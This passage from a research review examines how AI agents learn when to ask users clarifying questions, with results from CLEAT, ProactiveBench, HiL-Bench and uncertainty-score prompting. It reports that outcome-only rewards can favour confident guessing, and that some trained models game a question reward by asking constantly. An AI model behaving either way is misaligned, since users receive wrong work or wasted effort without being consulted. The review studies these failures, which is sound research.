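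Wang and colleagues use "steering" to mean that the agent recognises important decision points, shows them to the user, and follows the user's choice. They propose to measure this by having the user intervene at such a point, then comparing what the agent does next with what it should have done. They also argue that people will still need to be involved as models improve, despite the common objection that better models will soon make this unnecessary. As agents take on more complex work, they say, people have more decisions to make about what they want, and many of those depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person knows. For example, a more capable sales agent would still need someone to say who belongs to "the team".

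The criticism fits older tests better than those of 2026. InterruptBench, SWE-Interact and SWE-Together appeared before the paper and include a user who changes or corrects the work. In RealCLI, the user may also stop the agent midway. *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users who change as the work proceeds. Wang and colleagues call for simulated users but warn that current ones are too similar and "overly cooperative".

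But these tests mostly measure whether an agent obeys instructions. They seldom measure the other part of steering, which is whether the agent raises a decision with the user before making it. SWE-Interact's user approves any reasonable plan, so an agent gains nothing by offering alternatives. Yet offering a choice was the most common reason for Claude Code to stop, and 54% of the surveyed developers had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. To test this, researchers would need tasks with several acceptable solutions and users who prefer different ones. They could then check whether the agent raises the choice before it has built too much to change course.

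## Training agents to ask better

Blunt instructions made Codex ask far more often in HiL-Bench, but they could lead to needless questions in everyday work. Researchers have also tried to improve models' judgement about when to ask, mostly by training small models with simulated users.

### Why ordinary training can favour guessing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, asking a question when the instructions are complete uses up a turn and can't raise the reward. When the instructions are incomplete, a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the agent checked with the user. Trinh and colleagues argue that neither this kind of training nor training on human preferences penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong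 problem.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on incomplete tasks and rewarded only the outcome. Such training ought to help, because wrong guesses fail. The model's score on travel planning with a simulated user rose from 26.7% to 42.3%. But on AskMind, a test of questions with missing information, the share of tasks in which it resolved every gap barely changed, from 24.2% to 24.0%.

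In preference training, people or models compare replies, and training favours the ones they prefer. A rater who judges only the next turn may prefer a plausible answer over a clarifying question, because the question only helps a turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used preferences that cover two turns instead of one. On question answering, this worked better than standard single-turn labels, and it could also teach a model when to ask. The result is consistent with single-turn raters favouring answers over questions, but it doesn't prove that they do.

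*CollabLLM* (2025) looks further ahead. For each candidate reply, a simulation continues the conversation, and a scoring function R rates the whole conversation against the user's goal g. The reply's reward is the average over possible continuations:

reward of a reply = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation | g)]

Training can reward an agent for asking about a report's reader if the answer improves the report, even though the question adds no text.

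Some later methods reward the agent for how much information an answer provides, measured, for example, by how much the answer raises the probability the model gives to the user's true goal. Others, including CLEAT, compare the results of asking and not asking.

### Asking when stated uncertainty passes a threshold

Developers who can't retrain a model can prompt it to state how uncertain it is, but a single confidence score is hard to act on because it doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A shopping agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts are similar or because the user hasn't given a size, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

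Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model give two numbers at every step. Before it chooses an action, it rates its uncertainty about the request:

- 0 means the request is fully specified
- 0.5 means at least one detail is open and the user probably has a preference
- 1 means critical details are missing

The model must ask when this score is 0.5 or above. After choosing an action, it also states its confidence that the action will help. Both numbers stay in the conversation so the model can refer to them later.

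Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and on household chores in a text simulation, and made half of the tasks unclear. The unclear shopping requests lacked details such as colour, and the unclear chores lacked either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an unclear task, it received the complete request.

The table gives F1, which combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that came on unclear tasks with the share of unclear tasks that led to a request. The comparison method also keeps its confidence scores in the conversation but has no separate score for the request. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

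| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Separating the scores raised the average F1 from 0.21 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.50 to 0.68 on household tasks. But an agent that asked on every task would catch every unclear request and be right half the time, for an F1 of about 0.67. The two-score method clearly beat that in only three of the ten cases. When GPT-5.1 asked during shopping tasks, the request was unclear only 27% of the time. Perhaps it asked when it couldn't find a product that matched a detailed request.

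The threshold also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the agent would ask about the font of the sales report as readily as about its recipients. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 changed the average F1 by at most 0.03, while raising it to 0.75 cut the average F1 to 0.29 on shopping tasks and 0.50 on household tasks.

The extra assessment may also make the agent worse at the task. With two scores, DeepSeek's success on the household tasks fell from 56% to 23%. Across all models and five sets of tasks, the average drop was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Matsnev found that in some failed runs, agents reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and barely considered what to do. Matsnev recommends training models to make the distinction instead, and cites SAGE-Agent. In that work, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

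### How the reward sets the threshold

Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for a reasonable question. If its best guess has a chance p of being wrong, guessing earns 1 − p on average and asking earns r. The agent therefore learns to ask when p exceeds 1 − r. The last column applies this to the sales agent, whose guess about the quarter has a 30% chance of being wrong.

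| Reward for a question | Asks when the chance of error is above | With a 30% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, so never | Guesses |
| 0.5 | 50% | Guesses |
| 0.75 | 25% | Asks |
| 1 | 0%, so whenever there is any doubt | Asks |

To match the cost-benefit rule, r should equal 1 − c / L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong guess. For the quarter, that is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. For the email to an uncertain team, it is 1 − 15/600 = 0.975. No single fixed reward suits both decisions, so an agent trained with one will either ask too much about harmless details or too little about dangerous ones.

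De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProactiveBench*, tried the three nonzero values in the table. Their models handle images as well as text, and the tasks require help from the user, such as moving blocks that hide an object. Before training, the 22 models they tested identified these objects 98.3% of the time when they were visible. When the objects were hidden, the models rarely asked for the blocks to be moved and succeeded only 8.2% of the time. Hints about what to request raised average accuracy across the benchmark to 25.8%, no better than chance. In 16% of cases, models given hints kept requesting help until they ran out of steps.

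De Min and colleagues trained the model on sketches and cropped photographs, about 27,000 examples according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. The model gave eight answers to each example, and training favoured the ones with above-average rewards.

Training with a reward of 0.5 for a request raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 11.0% to 37.4%, and a reward of 0.75 raised it to 38.6%. (The Decoder mistakenly presents these two scores as belonging to different models.) OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.0% without this training, but that comparison may understate Qwen's gain. O4-mini scored 92.8% on the photographs, possibly because it had seen them in training. Without that set, o4-mini would average about 24%, and the Qwen model trained with the 0.75 reward would average 37%.

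When a request earned as much as a correct answer, Qwen asked for help an average of 15.1 times per task, up from 1.2 with a reward of 0.75. Its accuracy on a set of video frames fell from 55.6% to 5.4%. The other trained model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, reached 40.7% with the same reward and made only 3.7 requests per task. The formula describes only what earns the most reward, and LLaVA's tendency to decline to answer before training may have kept it from asking constantly.

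Qwen also improved on the five image sets it hadn't trained on, from an average of 12.5% to 35.0% with a reward of 0.75. But a high rate of requests doesn't prove a model understands what it needs. When De Min and colleagues offered untrained models useless requests, such as rewinding the video for a sketch, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna chose them 49% of the time, compared with 37% for useful ones. Repeating this check after training would help show whether a model has learned to recognise useful help or just to prefer asking.

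### Rewarding questions in programming and database tasks

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench tasks, using a reward designed to be easier to learn from than the benchmark's ASK-F1 score. Each question adds 0.3 if it targets a blocker and subtracts 0.1 if it is irrelevant or asks about a blocker that is already resolved. At the end of the task, the agent also receives a bonus equal to the share of blockers it found. Unlike ASK-F1, this reward gives no credit for repeated questions.

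In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question is therefore worthwhile, as far as the reward is concerned, whenever its chance of finding a blocker is above about 15%:

0.55 × chance of success > 0.1 × chance of failure

With the penalty at 0.1, an agent can waste five questions to find one more blocker and still gain points. Without a penalty, it could gain by asking without limit. If the penalty were 1, a question would need a 65% chance of finding a blocker to be worth asking. In the main HiL-Bench experiment, only 26% to 57% of each model's questions targeted a blocker, so a similar model would lose points on average by asking and would probably learn to stop.

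Trinh and colleagues trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software repairs, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. Both versions asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and improved their pass@3. Since the reward doesn't include passing the task, the better pass rate suggests that the agents used the answers. But with only 30 tasks of each kind, a single task changes pass@3 by more than three percentage points.

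Training on either database tasks or software repairs also improved the model's questions on the other, though by less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill. But every task in both sets has three to five blockers and the same ask tool, so a model that had only learned to expect several blockers per task would also improve in both domains. Adding tasks with complete instructions to the training and the test would show whether the model can also tell when not to ask.

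### Learning what a question adds

An agent that asks a question and then succeeds might have succeeded anyway. CLEAT tries to measure the difference. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, it runs the agent several times with a particular question answered and several times without it. In the runs without the question, the agent continues as it normally would and can still ask something later. The value of the question is

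average score with the question − average score without it

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. It books the right flight in two of two runs if it learns the user's deadline, but in only one of two if it continues without asking. Asking about the deadline is therefore worth the difference in success rates, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Asking which airline the user prefers would be worth nothing, because both flights are on the same one.

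Huang and colleagues use these runs to train both a small network, called the controller, and the agent. The controller learns to predict the value of a question from the conversation. The agent learns from each run's score relative to runs without the question. In the example, each run with the question counts as 0.5 better than continuing without it, so training makes the agent more likely to ask the question and use the answer well.

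A language model lists up to six missing details, and a template turns the chosen one into a question. Testing all six every time would take too many runs, so each round normally has five. Two runs include no question, two ask about a detail that is likely to be valuable, and one asks about another detail. This last run can reveal that the controller has underrated that detail. Questions with high predicted values appear more often in training, so Huang and colleagues adjust the weights to keep this from making the agent favour them by itself.

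The controller needs new data throughout training because the value of a question depends on the agent, which training changes. In one example, the user wanted a script to average a column of a data file but didn't say which column. Before training, the agent always used the first column. After training, it wrote a script that lets the user choose, so it had less need to ask. Training can also raise a question's value by teaching the agent to use the answer. When a user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane", the untrained agent copied the phrase into a faulty search, while the trained one found a suitable itinerary.

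In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The table compares CLEAT with other methods on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show results on IN3, a set of clear and vague instructions, and the others show results on AskMind.

| Method | Right decision on whether to ask | Missing details recovered | Tasks with every gap resolved | Correct answers |
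|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% | 54.3% | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| Reward for outcomes only | 66.1% | 53.7% | 24.0% | 39.7% |
| *CollabLLM* | 67.9% | 56.4% | 25.9% | 44.8% |
| Tuned value-of-information threshold | 71.9% | 58.6% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 77.5% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of the paper's main comparisons, but in four of them its lead was under two points, which is within the variation between training runs. The comparison may also be unfair to CollabLLM, because Huang and colleagues adapted it to a new model and trained it on a fixed set of simulated conversations.

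CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of IN3's vague instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Because the overall figure is lower, CLEAT must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the clear instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, and its score on the second would equal the percentage of instructions that are vague. Readers need that percentage to judge either figure.

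Some of the improvement comes from giving the agent a list of possible questions. An agent trained on outcomes alone scored 70.0% on the decision to ask when given the same list, four points more than without the list but 14 points below CLEAT. CLEAT's trained agent also kept much of its improvement without the controller. On travel planning, it scored 59.5% without the controller and 63.7% with it, compared with 50.5% for the best competing method.

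A threshold of zero makes sense only if the score includes a penalty for asking. Huang and colleagues set that penalty to zero when a benchmark doesn't specify one. With no penalty, the agent in the sales example would ask a question that saves one minute of rework even if the user needed 15 minutes to answer it. A developer could subtract a penalty from the score during training, but would have to estimate how large it should be, and that would differ between users.

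### How far the gains reach

CLEAT may help larger models less. Compared with training on outcomes alone, it raised the share of correct AskMind answers by about nine points for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but by only two points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of tasks with every gap resolved still rose by about five points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Size alone didn't make up for a lack of training. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model correctly decided whether to ask on 70.1% of IN3 instructions, well below the trained 4-billion-parameter model.

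The models trained in ProactiveBench, HiL-Bench and CLEAT have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model. Matsnev prompted the much stronger GPT-5.1 but did not train it, and its shopping results were the worst of the five. Anthropic already trains Claude to ask, but the effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of product changes using the session counts it has published.

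HiL-Bench provides the most relevant evidence for long tasks because its agents explore databases and large software projects before they find the gaps. ProactiveBench trained its models on single steps. CLEAT limited the agent's context to 8,192 tokens, which is too little for many long tasks. It also compares several continuations, which becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. Its full schedule allows up to 120 rounds, each with 16 conversations run five times, for a total of 9,600 runs. At about $10 per run, roughly what GPT-5.5 cost in SWE-Interact, the full schedule would cost about $96,000.

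In all three training experiments, the help came from a simulation or a fixed set of images. In CLEAT, the same language model played the user in training and in the tests, so the agent could have learned what works with that model. Testing with a different simulated user would be an easy first check. Training with users who sometimes forget or give wrong answers would also teach the agent to put less value on questions whose answers are unreliable.

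Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether CLEAT works with real people. Training with real people would also be hard, because the method has to restart from the same moment with the same user several times. Recorded sessions can't replace these repeated runs, because each recording contains only one continuation.
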